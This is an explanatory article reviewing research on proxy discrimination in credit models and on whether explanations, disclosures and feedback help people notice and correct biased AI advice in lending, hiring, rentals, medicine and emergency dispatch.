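| Full-time job | The weight for this category | +0.50 |
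| Loan amount | 0.9 standard deviations above average, times a weight of −0.4 | −0.36 |
| Women's college | The weight for this category | −0.90 |
| Total | | −0.56 |

The total converts to a 36% probability that she will repay on time. If she had gone to a co-ed college with a weight of 0, her total would be 0.34 and her probability 58%. With a 50% cut-off, her college alone changes the decision from approval to refusal.

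The loan officer sees three bars, one each for the job, the loan and the college. The bars and the intercept add up exactly to the model's total, so the chart shows everything the model used. It has no bar for gender, and its longest bar is labeled with the name of a college.

The model can learn this weight even if the college has no effect on repayment. Suppose that in the lender's records 72% of men and 28% of women repaid on time, and that 98% of the college's former students were women. About 28.9% of them would have repaid on time, compared with 50% from a co-ed college with equal numbers of men and women. In log-odds, the units in which the model adds up its points, that is a difference of

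$$\ln\frac{0.289}{0.711} - \ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} \approx -0.90$$

The model has never received anyone's gender, but it has learned the gap between men and women from the colleges they attended. The chart doesn't show whether the college matters because of gender or for another reason, such as its graduates having lower incomes.

Something similar may happen in real data. In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. They measured the importance of each input with SHAP, which extends feature attribution to complicated models. Race scored 0.010 and education 0.891, yet the ratio of favourable predictions between racial groups was only 0.564. They suggest that race affected the predictions through proxies. The gap doesn't prove this, because average incomes differed between racial groups in 1994. But a user who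 looked only at the importance of race would have had no reason to check for proxies.

With complicated models, the bar for the proxy can be unreliable too. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that SHAP may divide the credit between a protected attribute and its proxies in a way that misleads people about the source of discrimination. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) analyses pairs of inputs that are strongly correlated and about equally useful, such as zip code and income. Zip code might rank third in importance in one model and eighth in another with the same design and data, only because training started from a different random number. For such pairs, an audit of one model is about as reliable as a coin flip. The paper proposes training several models and combining their attributions.

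### An experiment with direct and indirect bias

Goyal and colleagues tested whether people could notice bias that came through a proxy when the chart was simple and accurate. They started with about 14,000 real loans from the lending website Prosper and assigned each borrower an invented gender, so that 60% of men and 40% of women repaid on time. They then assigned each borrower a university that depended on gender. The universities were all liberal arts colleges, some of them women's colleges, and had similar rankings so that prestige would not confuse the results. One type of model used gender (direct bias) and the other used university (indirect bias). No other input that participants saw was a strong proxy for gender.

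The researchers recruited 369 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 350, in six conditions:

| Biased input in the profile | Disclosure between the phases | Participants without explanations | Participants with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Bias | 51 | 68 |
| University | Bias and correlation | 48 | 69 |
| University | Bias only | 45 | 69 |

Each participant judged ten loan profiles, answered a survey, read the disclosure, judged ten more profiles and answered the survey again. In every set of ten, the model favoured three of the five men and two of the five women. Participants chose between late and on-time repayment on a five-point scale, and a neutral answer counted as agreement with the model. Nobody mentioned fairness to participants until they had judged the first ten profiles.

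The bias disclosure gave the model's rates for men and women and stated that they broke the 80% rule. The correlation disclosure was a chart ordering the universities from most associated with women to most associated with men. Participants in the "bias only" university conditions learned that a system can discriminate through a proxy, but the example was zip code as a proxy for race, so they had to connect this to women's colleges themselves.

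### What people noticed and what they decided

The table gives the estimated effect of each change. An asterisk marks effects that were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. A negative number in the fairness column means people rated the model as less fair to different genders, which was correct here.

| Bias | What was added | Fairness rating | Impact ratio | Accuracy (percentage points) |
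|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Explanations | −0.89* | −0.13* | +4* |
| Direct | Bias disclosure, without explanations | −0.29 | +0.09 | −1 |
| Direct | Bias disclosure, with explanations | −0.01 | +0.09 | −1 |
| Indirect | Explanations | +0.11 | −0.10* | +2* |
| Indirect | Bias disclosure, without explanations | −0.21 | +0.04 | 0 |
| Indirect | Both disclosures, without explanations | −0.42* | +0.06 | −2* |
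| Indirect | Bias disclosure, with explanations | −0.43* | +0.10* | −2* |
| Indirect | Both disclosures, with explanations | −0.66* | +0.16* | −2* |

Explanations helped people notice the bias when the chart had a bar for gender, but made no significant difference when it had a bar for the university. Disclosing the bias then lowered fairness ratings among people who had explanations. Among people without explanations, ratings fell significantly only after the correlation was disclosed as well.

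People who trusted AI more in general were also less likely to notice the indirect bias, but trust made no significant difference when the bias was direct. Men and other participants did not differ significantly in how fair they thought the model was.

Explanations alone made decisions less equal, as measured by the impact ratio, for both kinds of bias. Approvals of women fell by 13 percentage points when the chart showed gender and by 7 points when it showed the university, while approvals of men did not change significantly. With five women in each set, a 13-point drop means about two fewer approvals of women for every three participants.

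For indirect bias, disclosures made people's treatment of men and women significantly more equal only when people also had explanations. Both disclosures together raised approvals of women by 10 points, or one extra woman for every two participants. Without explanations, the disclosures still changed people's opinion of the model.

The evidence that explanations make disclosures work is weaker than the significance asterisks suggest. Disclosures raised the impact ratio by 0.16 with explanations and by 0.06 without. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the difference between those gains has a standard error of about 0.06, so it isn't statistically significant. People who saw explanations also had more room to improve, because the explanations had already lowered their impact ratio by 0.10. Their net gain was about 0.06, the same as with disclosures alone.

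Goyal and colleagues also compared people who had neither explanations nor disclosures with people who had both. Those who had both were more aware of the bias, but their impact ratio was not significantly different, whichever kind of bias they faced. The disclosures seem mainly to have offset the harm done by the explanations.

The study also had no group that judged both sets of profiles without any disclosure, so some of the change between the first and second set could come from practice, or from people approving more women because they had just read about the 80% rule.

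Explanations raised accuracy by a few points, and disclosures tended to lower it slightly. The researchers partly built this apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy into the data. They had invented the borrowers' genders and universities, so they had no true outcomes for the edited profiles and estimated each person's chance of repaying from the original record and the 60% and 40% rates. If half of all loans are repaid on time, someone with an otherwise even chance counts as 60% likely to repay as a man and 40% likely as a woman. Anyone who ignored gender, as the law requires, would therefore lose accuracy on this measure.

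### Did explanations help people justify the advice?

Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations led people to rationalise the model's unfair predictions instead of challenging them. Participants' written comments give this some support. People without explanations used their own opinions of the universities, and one had "never heard of Kenyon College". People with explanations tended to repeat the model's assessment. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", and seems to have taken the long red bar in the explanation as a fact about the college's quality.

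This account fits direct bias less well. Few people would openly defend a bar that counts against someone for being a woman, and many participants wrote that they were trying to ignore gender. Those who mentioned gender when judging a woman tended to predict on-time repayment or stay neutral. Yet approvals of women fell more in this condition than in the university condition. People could still have rationalised their decisions by citing the other bars. One participant, for example, pointed to the "large amount of negatives aside from gender".

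Simple deference to the model also explains much of this evidence. Suppose people approve 60% of women and 62% of men without explanations, and explanations move them halfway towards the model's rates of 40% and 60%. They would then approve 50% of women and 61% of men. As in the experiment, approvals would fall sharply for women and hardly change for men, even if nobody looked for a justification.

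Some comments suggest that participants were adding up factors or deferring to the AI rather than looking for reasons. After learning of the direct bias, one participant agreed that a woman would pay late because she had "more negatives than positives", although the positives would have outweighed the negatives without the bar for gender. Another thought that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to".

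The comments can't settle this because participants wrote them after deciding, and only for selected profiles, so the reasons they gave may not be what influenced them. A better test would keep the recommendation the same and change only the chart, for example by hiding the university bar from half the participants. If people use that bar to justify the advice, hiding it should raise approvals of applicants from women's colleges. If they trust a system more just because it comes with a chart, hiding one bar should make little difference.

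Participants who recognised the bias also had trouble acting on it. One person who thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college still did not know how to spot discrimination in the charts. After the correlation disclosure, some people struggled to remember which universities were co-ed, and many who saw the bias gave a neutral answer, which the researchers counted as following the model. Since the university profiles never showed gender, nobody could identify the women who had gone to co-ed colleges.

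### Finding proxies so that a screen can name them

A label beside the bar, such as "98% of this college's students are women", would mean users didn't have to remember the correlation. Goyal and colleagues could have written one easily because they had created the correlation themselves. A real lender would first have to find its proxies. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 people involved in fair lending and found that firms test for discrimination in widely different ways. Some keep green, yellow and red lists of variables.

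Nearly every method requires data on which group people belong to, at least for a test sample. US lenders and insurers often lack data on race, so they estimate it from surnames, addresses and sometimes first names.

**Adding the protected attribute to the model.** *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a test drafted by Colorado's insurance regulator, in which an insurer fits its model with and without estimated race. Any variable whose weight shifts may be contributing to unfair discrimination. In the invented lending example, adding gender would move the college's weight from −0.9 to about 0 and give being a woman a weight of about −1.9. This shift shows that the college counted only because of gender. A weaker test is to check how well the inputs predict race. Inputs that predict it well could act as a substitute for race, but the pricing model may not use them that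 way.

**Looking for revealing values.** Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test that asks whether any single value of an input gives away a person's group. The threshold depends on the group's share of the population, $\pi$, and on how strong the evidence must be, $B$:

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

A $B$ of 19 means the value must be 19 times as common among members of the group as among everyone else. Women are half the population, so the threshold for them is 95%, which a college with 98% women exceeds. For a group that makes up 3% of the population, the threshold is 37%. A fixed threshold of 95% would almost never detect a proxy for such a small group.

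The test's results are specific enough to show on a screen. In census data, it identified "husband" as a proxy for being male, and China, India and Vietnam as countries of origin that act as proxies for being Asian or Pacific Islander. An older measure, mutual information, gave "United States" a higher score than any of them because it measures average association and misses rare values.

Sharma's test requires someone to choose $B$, and a low value can produce misleading labels. With $B$ set at 3, the lack of a high-school diploma counted as a proxy for "some other race" in Californian data, although that group's estimated share of people without a diploma was only about 29%. A user who read "proxy for race" beside that bar and assumed that applicants without a diploma belonged to that group would be wrong about most of them.

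Using estimated race causes further errors. If the estimates give members of a group a 90% probability of belonging to it and everyone else 10%, then when 95% of the people with some value belong to the group, the group's share appears to be 86%, so the threshold has to be lowered. The test doesn't work for zip codes if the race estimates use addresses. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

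In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) look for proxies in the explanation of a single decision. Their program removes facts about an applicant one at a time and keeps only those needed to guarantee the same result. It then compares the remaining facts with known rules about real people.

Sonna and Grastien give the example of Yahya, a single man who wants a loan to buy a car and whom a model rates as a good credit risk. The explanation lists his age, savings, marital status, the length of his last loan and the purpose of the new one, but not his gender. However, no single woman in the German credit records they used had borrowed to buy a car. The explanation can therefore apply only to men, so they classify the decision as biased.

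A screen could tell the user that these reasons apply only to men. But the method needs a complete set of rules linking the inputs to gender, and the rules can't have exceptions. One woman with a car loan would break the rule that only men have car loans. A college where 98% of students are women would not count as a proxy, although it would be a strong one in practice.

*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) introduced the Equal Treatment Inspector, a second model that tries to predict each person's gender or race using only the bars in their explanation, which show how much each input counted for or against them. If it does better than chance, the audited model is treating the groups differently. This can happen even when approval rates are equal, because one input may favour women while another counts against them. An explanation of the inspector then shows which bars revealed the group. *Statistical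 and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) includes the inspector in a wider set of auditing methods.

This approach requires group labels but no list of suspected stand-ins, and it can detect inputs that reveal gender only in combination. But if women tend to ask for smaller loans, the bar for loan amount will also help the inspector infer gender, and someone still has to decide whether using loan amount is fair.

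**Measuring each input's share of the gap.** Daish and colleagues used simulated values in their parole charts, but they also describe how to calculate real ones. The program measures the gap between two groups, shuffles one input at random among all the people, and measures the gap again. With $S$ as the original gap and $S_{kj}$ as the gap after the $k$-th of $K$ shuffles of input $j$, the input's contribution is

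$$i_j = S - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_{kj}$$

If shuffling the colleges reduces a 20-point gap to 5 points on average, the college accounts for 15 points. The gap can be in approval rates or in how often the model is right. Measuring the first requires only group labels, while measuring the second also requires the true outcomes.

**Tracing cause and effect.** *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) separates the direct effect of race on loan denials from the effect that passes through other variables, called mediators. Write $Y(a, m)$ for the decision on a person in group $a$ with mediators $m$, and $M(a)$ for the mediators that the person would have in that group. The two average effects are

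$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))]$$

$$\text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))]$$

The invented lending model doesn't take gender as an input, so gender has no direct effect on its output and the whole gap is indirect. Calculating these effects requires data on each person's group and assumptions about which variables race or gender affects. The data alone can't confirm those assumptions.

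Even with a correct label, the user still has to judge whether the input is acceptable. Credit scores differ between racial groups, but Sharma notes that lenders have reviewed them and agreed they are acceptable. A label that gives only the correlation with race or gender would make a credit score look as suspect as attendance at a women's college. The user would also need to know how well the input predicts repayment among people of the same group. In the lending example, attendance at a women's college would not help predict repayment among women.

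Some proxies are also spread across many inputs, so there is no single bar to label. One input, such as a name on a CV, can reveal gender, but so can a person's whole browsing history, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out. Sharma's test examines one input at a time, so it would miss a set of web pages that reveal gender only together. The inspector could detect them, but the screen would then need an explanation of how perhaps hundreds of small bars combine.

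## Do explanations lead people to make fairer decisions with a biased system?

Even when an interface correctly labels every proxy, the user still has to decide what to do about each applicant. Someone who learns that a system is biased may rely on it less and reject more of its recommendations. The extra rejections make decisions more accurate only if they fall mainly on bad recommendations, and fairer only if they narrow the gap between groups.

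### Overriding more and overriding better

Suppose a system advises on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right about 70 of them. Overriding the advice means deciding the opposite, so it corrects a mistake when the advice is wrong and creates one when the advice is right. Three invented users receive the same 100 recommendations:

| User | Right advice accepted | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
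|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 56 | 14 | 24 | 6 | 62 |
| Suspicious | 42 | 28 | 18 | 12 | 54 |
| Discerning | 55 | 15 | 5 | 25 | 80 |

The suspicious user catches twice as many of the system's errors as the trusting user, but also rejects twice as much good advice and makes fewer correct decisions overall. The discerning user overrides 40 recommendations, the same number as the suspicious user, and makes 80 correct decisions.

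If the system is right with probability $a$, and a person overrides right and wrong advice at the same rate $r$, the person's accuracy is

$$a(1-r) + (1-a)r = a - (2a-1)r$$

When the system is right more than half the time, extra overriding of this indiscriminate kind lowers accuracy.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two faults that a simple count of overrides mixes together. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the system when the two disagree:

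$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

Here $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ is the system's recommendation, and $y^{H}$ is what the person would have decided alone. A person can follow the system too often, too rarely, or as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

For example, a loan officer and a system disagree about 50 applicants. Twenty of the files contain a sign that the system has probably made a mistake, and the officer is right about 16 of those. The system is right about 26 of the other 30. The best policy is to overrule the system on the 20 and follow it on the 30, which gives 42 correct decisions. An officer who misses the sign and follows the system in 30 cases picked at random relies on it just as much but gets only 26 right on average, fewer than the 30 that come from following the system every time.

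### Highlighted words in short biographies

The loan experiment did not show whether people respond to an explanation's content or merely to its presence. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) tested this by keeping the recommendations the same and changing only the explanation. In the study, 600 people read 14 short online biographies and decided whether each person described was a professor or a teacher, with a small bonus for every right answer. Recruiters face a similar task when they search for candidates online.

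The researchers trained two models on separate vocabularies. One used 543 words relevant to the jobs, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used 214 words that predict gender, including pronouns and "husband" but also "dance" and "engineering". They then chose biographies on which both models gave the same answer. One group of participants saw the job-related words highlighted, another saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw only the recommendation.

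The advice was right about eight of the 14 people. All six mistakes followed stereotypes, with three women professors labelled as teachers and three men teachers labelled as professors. But the advice also correctly labelled three other women as teachers and three other men as professors. A participant who worked out that the system was biased would therefore still have needed the biographies to tell which of the six women labelled as teachers were really professors.

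In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article, Gallaga reports that people who saw gendered words highlighted overrode the advice 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job-related words highlighted. Their overrides were no more accurate. Average accuracy was 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, differences that were not statistically significant. Compared with no highlights, highlighting gendered words significantly increased overrides of correct advice.

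These accuracy figures are a fairly direct test of whether the highlights helped people tell good advice from bad. If they had, accuracy should have risen. The system was right only slightly more than half the time, so overriding it indiscriminately 4.5 percentage points more often would have lowered accuracy by less than one point.

The highlights did change the gender gap in errors. Without highlights, participants mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers but only 21.9% of men professors, a gap of 19.3 points (calculated before rounding). Gendered highlights cut the gap to 9.7 points, because participants mistook fewer women professors and somewhat more men professors for teachers. Job-related highlights widened the gap.

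The gap in error rates between women and men can halve while the total number of mistakes stays the same. In a hypothetical case, if people misjudge 30 of 100 women professors and 10 of 100 men professors, the gap is 20 points. If they then misjudge 25 women and 15 men, the gap falls to 10 points, but there are still 40 mistakes. This is progress for an employer who wants errors to fall equally on men and women, but not for one who hoped human reviewers would catch the system's mistakes.

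Participants who rated the system as less fair overrode its advice more often, but the balance between helpful and harmful overrides was about the same at every rating level. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the system's fairness 2.54 on average when they saw gendered words and 3.53 when they saw job-related ones. Those who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52% of the advice, and those who gave the highest overrode 31%. Participants rated the system after finishing the task, so some may also have rated it lower because they had often disagreed with it.

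The two models gave the same advice, with the same errors, but people saw the one that appeared to use sensible words as fairer and resisted it less. A company could exploit this. Schoeffer and colleagues point to earlier research in which developers built explanations that hide a model's use of sensitive information, a practice known as "fairwashing".

The experiment showed each participant only one kind of highlight. A real model may highlight "phd" in one biography, "husband" in the next and both in a third, and people might then react to individual cases instead of forming a view of the whole system. The researchers also picked biographies that were hard to classify, which made it harder for anyone to do well.

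### Bids for rooms in New York

In the biography experiment, an explanation that exposed the use of gender at least pushed people away from stereotypes, but exposing the use of race had the opposite effect in a rental market. In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (Wang, Liang and Yin, 2023), participants acted as travel agents and bid for one-night stays in New York City. Each listing had 21 details, including the host's race. The host accepted any bid at or above a secret asking price, taken from real Airbnb data. The agent earned half of what was left of the client's budget, so the most profitable bid was exactly the asking price.

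Some participants bid without help. The others had an AI model that predicted the asking price. The researchers forced the low-bias version of the model to give similar predictions for Black and white hosts, but did not constrain the high-bias version. Half of the participants with a model also saw SHAP explanations, which coloured each detail red if it raised the predicted price and blue if it lowered it. For the high-bias model, the explanations consistently showed that having a Black host lowered the prediction by a relatively large amount.

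Two of the first ten listings were close matches except for the host's race, and participants saw them one after the other. Participants read on the screen that the first listing was no longer available and that a similar one nearby had a host of a different race. They could also see their first bid. Few real interfaces would make the two listings so easy to compare.

The measure of unfairness compares bids as a share of the client's budget:

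$$\text{disparity} = \text{average}\left(\frac{\text{bid}}{\text{budget}}\right)_{\text{Black hosts}} - \text{average}\left(\frac{\text{bid}}{\text{budget}}\right)_{\text{white hosts}}$$

A negative number means lower bids to Black hosts. After removing inattentive people, the researchers analysed 459 participants, with these median results:

| Participants with AI help | Matched pair | All ten listings |
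|---|---|---|
| Low-bias model | −0.008 | −0.004 |
| High-bias model | −0.032 | −0.082 |
| No explanations | 0 | −0.011 |
| Explanations | −0.036 | −0.023 |

Both the more biased model and the explanations made bids significantly less equal. On a $200 budget, a disparity of −0.036 means offering the Black host $7.20 less for almost the same room. The median participant without explanations offered both hosts the same amount.

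Wang and colleagues also measured how far the AI moved each bid. If $b$ is the participant's bid, $a$ the AI's prediction and $c$ the average bid for that listing by people without AI, the influence is

$$I = \frac{b-c}{a-c}$$

Suppose people without AI bid $150 on average, the AI predicts $110 and a participant bids $130. The AI's influence is 0.5, because the bid has moved halfway to the prediction. When the high-bias model predicted a lower price, it had more influence on bids for Black hosts than for white ones. Explanations seemed to strengthen this effect, but the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061).

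The researchers suggest that the colours led people to treat the model's bias as a real pattern in the market. Participants also had a financial reason to do so. Among comparable listings in the data, Black hosts charged an average of $134.60 and white hosts $161.80, so an agent who took race into account could predict asking prices better and earn more. The explanations may have helped people understand what the model was doing, as intended, and some may then have used that information for profit.

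Participants were still less biased than the model they used, so they resisted some of its advice. The published comparison of explanations combines the low-bias and high-bias groups, so it is unclear whether the colours did more harm when there was more bias to reveal.

The second half of the experiment tested whether the bias would persist without the AI. The researchers told participants that their free trial of the AI had ended and gave them ten more listings to bid on alone. The disparity no longer differed significantly between any of the groups. Participants had used the AI for only ten listings and did not learn whether their bids had succeeded until the end, so they had little opportunity or reason to adopt its bias. A letting agent who uses a biased tool every day for a year might adopt more of its bias.

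### Heat maps on chest X-rays

Both experiments used members of the public, who may know little about hiring or rental prices. Professionals might read an explanation more critically. A team led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

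Each clinician saw two patients without AI help and six with it. For three of those six, the AI was a standard model. For the other three, it was a model the researchers had biased, for example to predict a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw each prediction explained with a heat map, a coloured overlay on the X-ray that marks the areas the model used most.

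| AI advice | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI, and their accuracy fell by 11.3 points with the biased model. Heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of that loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which was not statistically significant. They could have lowered accuracy slightly or prevented more than half the loss. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would still be less accurate than without AI.

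The Hospitalist reported that the loss came mainly from a fall in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. The biased advice therefore mostly led clinicians to diagnose disease in patients who did not have it.

### Why a strange heat map may not look like a warning

The biased model's heat maps looked very different from the standard model's. In the University of Michigan's examples in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the standard model highlights part of the lung in a patient with pneumonia, while the age-based model highlights the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, because bone density is a sign of age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought these maps were obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model when they saw them.

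To treat the map as a warning, a clinician has to notice that the colour lies outside the lungs, remember that pneumonia affects the lungs, and conclude that the model has made a mistake rather than found something subtle. The map doesn't help with the last step because it marks a place without giving a reason or mentioning age. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

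A clinician may also have good reasons to give a strange map the benefit of the doubt. People use AI partly in the hope that it will detect things they can't, and a model that relied only on the areas a doctor would check would add little. The standard model's maps, which were mixed in with the biased ones, may have encouraged this trust. A sentence like "this prediction depends mainly on signs of the patient's age" would remove most of the guesswork, but someone would first have to discover what the model was using.

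Clinicians could also have caught the error by examining the lungs on the X-ray themselves. Research cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a paper on AI advice that combines several kinds of data, suggests that people's ability to check a claim themselves predicts their reliance better than the presence of an explanation does. But respiratory failure is hard to diagnose, and clinicians who are wrong about a quarter of the time on their own can't easily tell which diagnosis is wrong when they disagree with the model.

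### How far does a clinical shortcut resemble discrimination?

A model that uses signs of age to predict pneumonia has learned what researchers call a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data without being evidence for it in the individual patient. Some shortcuts have nothing to do with social groups. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. If visiting habits changed, its predictions would go wrong, but the errors would not fall on any particular group.

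The age shortcut is closer to discrimination. Age is a protected attribute, bone density acts as a proxy for it, and the model treats older patients differently. Those without pneumonia may then get treatment they don't need. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, told the university that a model could also learn from records in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. It might then rate women as lower risk, and clinicians who relied on it could amplify the original bias.

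The comparison has limits. The experiment measured diagnostic accuracy, not the gap between older and younger patients, so it provides direct evidence about over-reliance on biased advice but only indirect evidence about fairness. In medicine, other doctors can also establish the correct answer later, and a clinician who discovers the age shortcut has good reason to reject it because following it makes the diagnosis worse. In lending or renting, a group difference may really predict the outcome, and the objection to using it is legal or moral. Unlike the clinicians, the travel agents could profit from the model's bias.

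Clinicians' difficulty with heat maps probably also applies to fairness. People who miss a mistake they are trained and motivated to catch are unlikely to do better at catching a bias that is plausible and profitable.

### What larger bodies of research show

Explanations also failed to offset the harm from incorrect advice in five personnel-selection experiments with 1,403 students and human-resources employees (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024, *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*). When the advice is good, explanations often add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with AI predictions. It was 88.5% when they also saw heat maps, but this further increase was not statistically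 significant. A meta-analysis cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also found that AI help improved performance but that explanations had no additional effect.

An average effect of zero can hide opposite effects. If explanations only make people follow a system more often, they improve accuracy when the system is good and reduce it when the system is poor. Schoeffer and colleagues note that some reported gains from explanations may have arisen this way, without people's judgement improving.

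Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for conditions in which explanations do help. They re-analysed a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 74 studies and 370 separate results. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Berger and colleagues divided the results according to whether participants had learned the correct answer after each case:

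| Studies with explanations | Number of results | Performance compared with the better of person and AI | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback after each case | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The unit is Hedges' $g$, a difference expressed in standard deviations. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. One interpretation is that people need to see when a system is wrong to learn which explanations should worry them.

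The −0.31 compares the person and AI together with the better of the two alone, not with the same pair without explanations, so it does not measure how much explanations reduced performance. The evidence for feedback is correlational. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none randomly assigned people to receive it or not, so those 10 may have differed from the rest in other ways. The re-analysis measured performance on tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices, and did not examine whether decisions were fair to different groups.

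Guo and colleagues make a theoretical point that helps explain why the averages are so low. A program computes an explanation from the case and the model, so an ideal decision-maker who knew the case, the recommendation and exactly how the model behaves would learn nothing from it. Explanations can help real people only by saving them effort or by making up for what they don't know about the model. Highlighting the word "husband" does neither for someone trying to find out whether a particular woman is a professor.

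### Could better explanations or training help?

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments tested poor explanations on people who had no practice reading them. Jabbour called for better explanation tools, and Suman Pal, a physician at the University of New Mexico who was not involved in the study, told The Hospitalist that research should explore how to train clinicians to recognise AI's limitations. Several newer studies are relevant to this argument.

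Daish and colleagues reported that giving people an explanation of the AI's bias itself made their parole decisions fairer. The explanation was a chart, refined with pilot participants, that has a bar for each factor and a red dotted line marking the size and direction of the AI's overall bias. Pointing at a bar brings up a note on the effect of that factor's bias. This is the most encouraging result for explanations, although some of the improvement may have come from the reminder that the AI was biased rather than from the details in the bars. Comparing the full chart with a one-line warning could separate the two effects.

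Explanations also helped some people without medical training. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of radiology reports, found that participants who had started with a wrong answer and then received a wrong prediction from the AI shifted towards the correct answer when they saw the AI's explanation. The researchers think that explanations prompt people to reflect on their own decisions. Unlike a coloured patch over a collar bone, an explanation that quotes a written report gives the reader something to check.

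People may prefer an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions. The medical imaging review describes an experiment in which 118 participants saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction than two kinds of highlighting, but the participants were not medical experts.

Designers could also hide bad advice instead of explaining it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians who chose treatments for respiratory failure. On the cases where the AI was wrong, clinicians chose treatments correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Withholding the wrong predictions and displaying a message that the model "defers to you" recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

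The message also changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. They left more patients without a treatment they needed, although they had ticked a box to confirm that a patient whose prediction was withheld might or might not have the condition. Some may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice, which gives some support for training. The researchers could withhold the wrong predictions only because they already knew the diagnoses. A hospital would need a way to spot likely errors in advance, and a biased model's confidence scores may be just as high for the group it misjudges as for everyone else.

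Feedback has the most evidence behind it of any kind of training, but it is hardest to provide where discrimination is the concern. A lender learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the women it refused would have, and those refusals are the decisions a biased system is most likely to get wrong. An employer never sees how a rejected candidate would have performed. Feedback on single outcomes also teaches people to predict accurately, which may not make their decisions fairer. In the rental market, a travel agent who learned from every bid might have discovered that offering Black hosts less money was profitable.

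## How do the wording of advice and warnings about errors change reliance?

Explanations and training both depend on users working out where a system goes wrong. An interface can also change how much people follow advice without revealing anything about the model. A designer can reword a recommendation, add a warning about errors, label the advice as coming from a person or a machine, or make users decide before they see it. These changes are easy to make, and they work even when the model's maker keeps its workings secret. In an experiment on emergency calls, decisions showed no significant bias when the same biased advice was worded differently, although nothing on the screen indicated the bias.

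### "Call the police" or "risk of violence"

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to respond to eight calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man having a mental health emergency. Participants read a summary of each call and either sent medical help or called the police, with instructions to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. Both kinds of mistake are dangerous because medical staff may meet a violent patient, or armed officers may arrive at the home of someone who is ill and harmless.

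The researchers assigned race and religion to the summaries at random, so the same call could be about an African-American man for one participant and a white man for another. Some summaries indicated that the man was Muslim, and the rest did not mention religion.

About a fifth of the participants decided alone. The others received advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. One suggested calling the police equally often for every group, and the other suggested it much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Training on just 2,000 short example sentences was enough to create the biased version.

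The advice also took one of two forms. Some participants saw a recommendation about what to do, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag that only described the call, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the model favoured medical help, the flag groups saw no flag.

The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of calling the police for one group of men with the odds for another. A value of 1 means equal treatment. If clinicians called the police on 40% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police on about 51% of African-American men in the same situations. Asterisks mark values that differ significantly from 1.

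| Participants | Men compared | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
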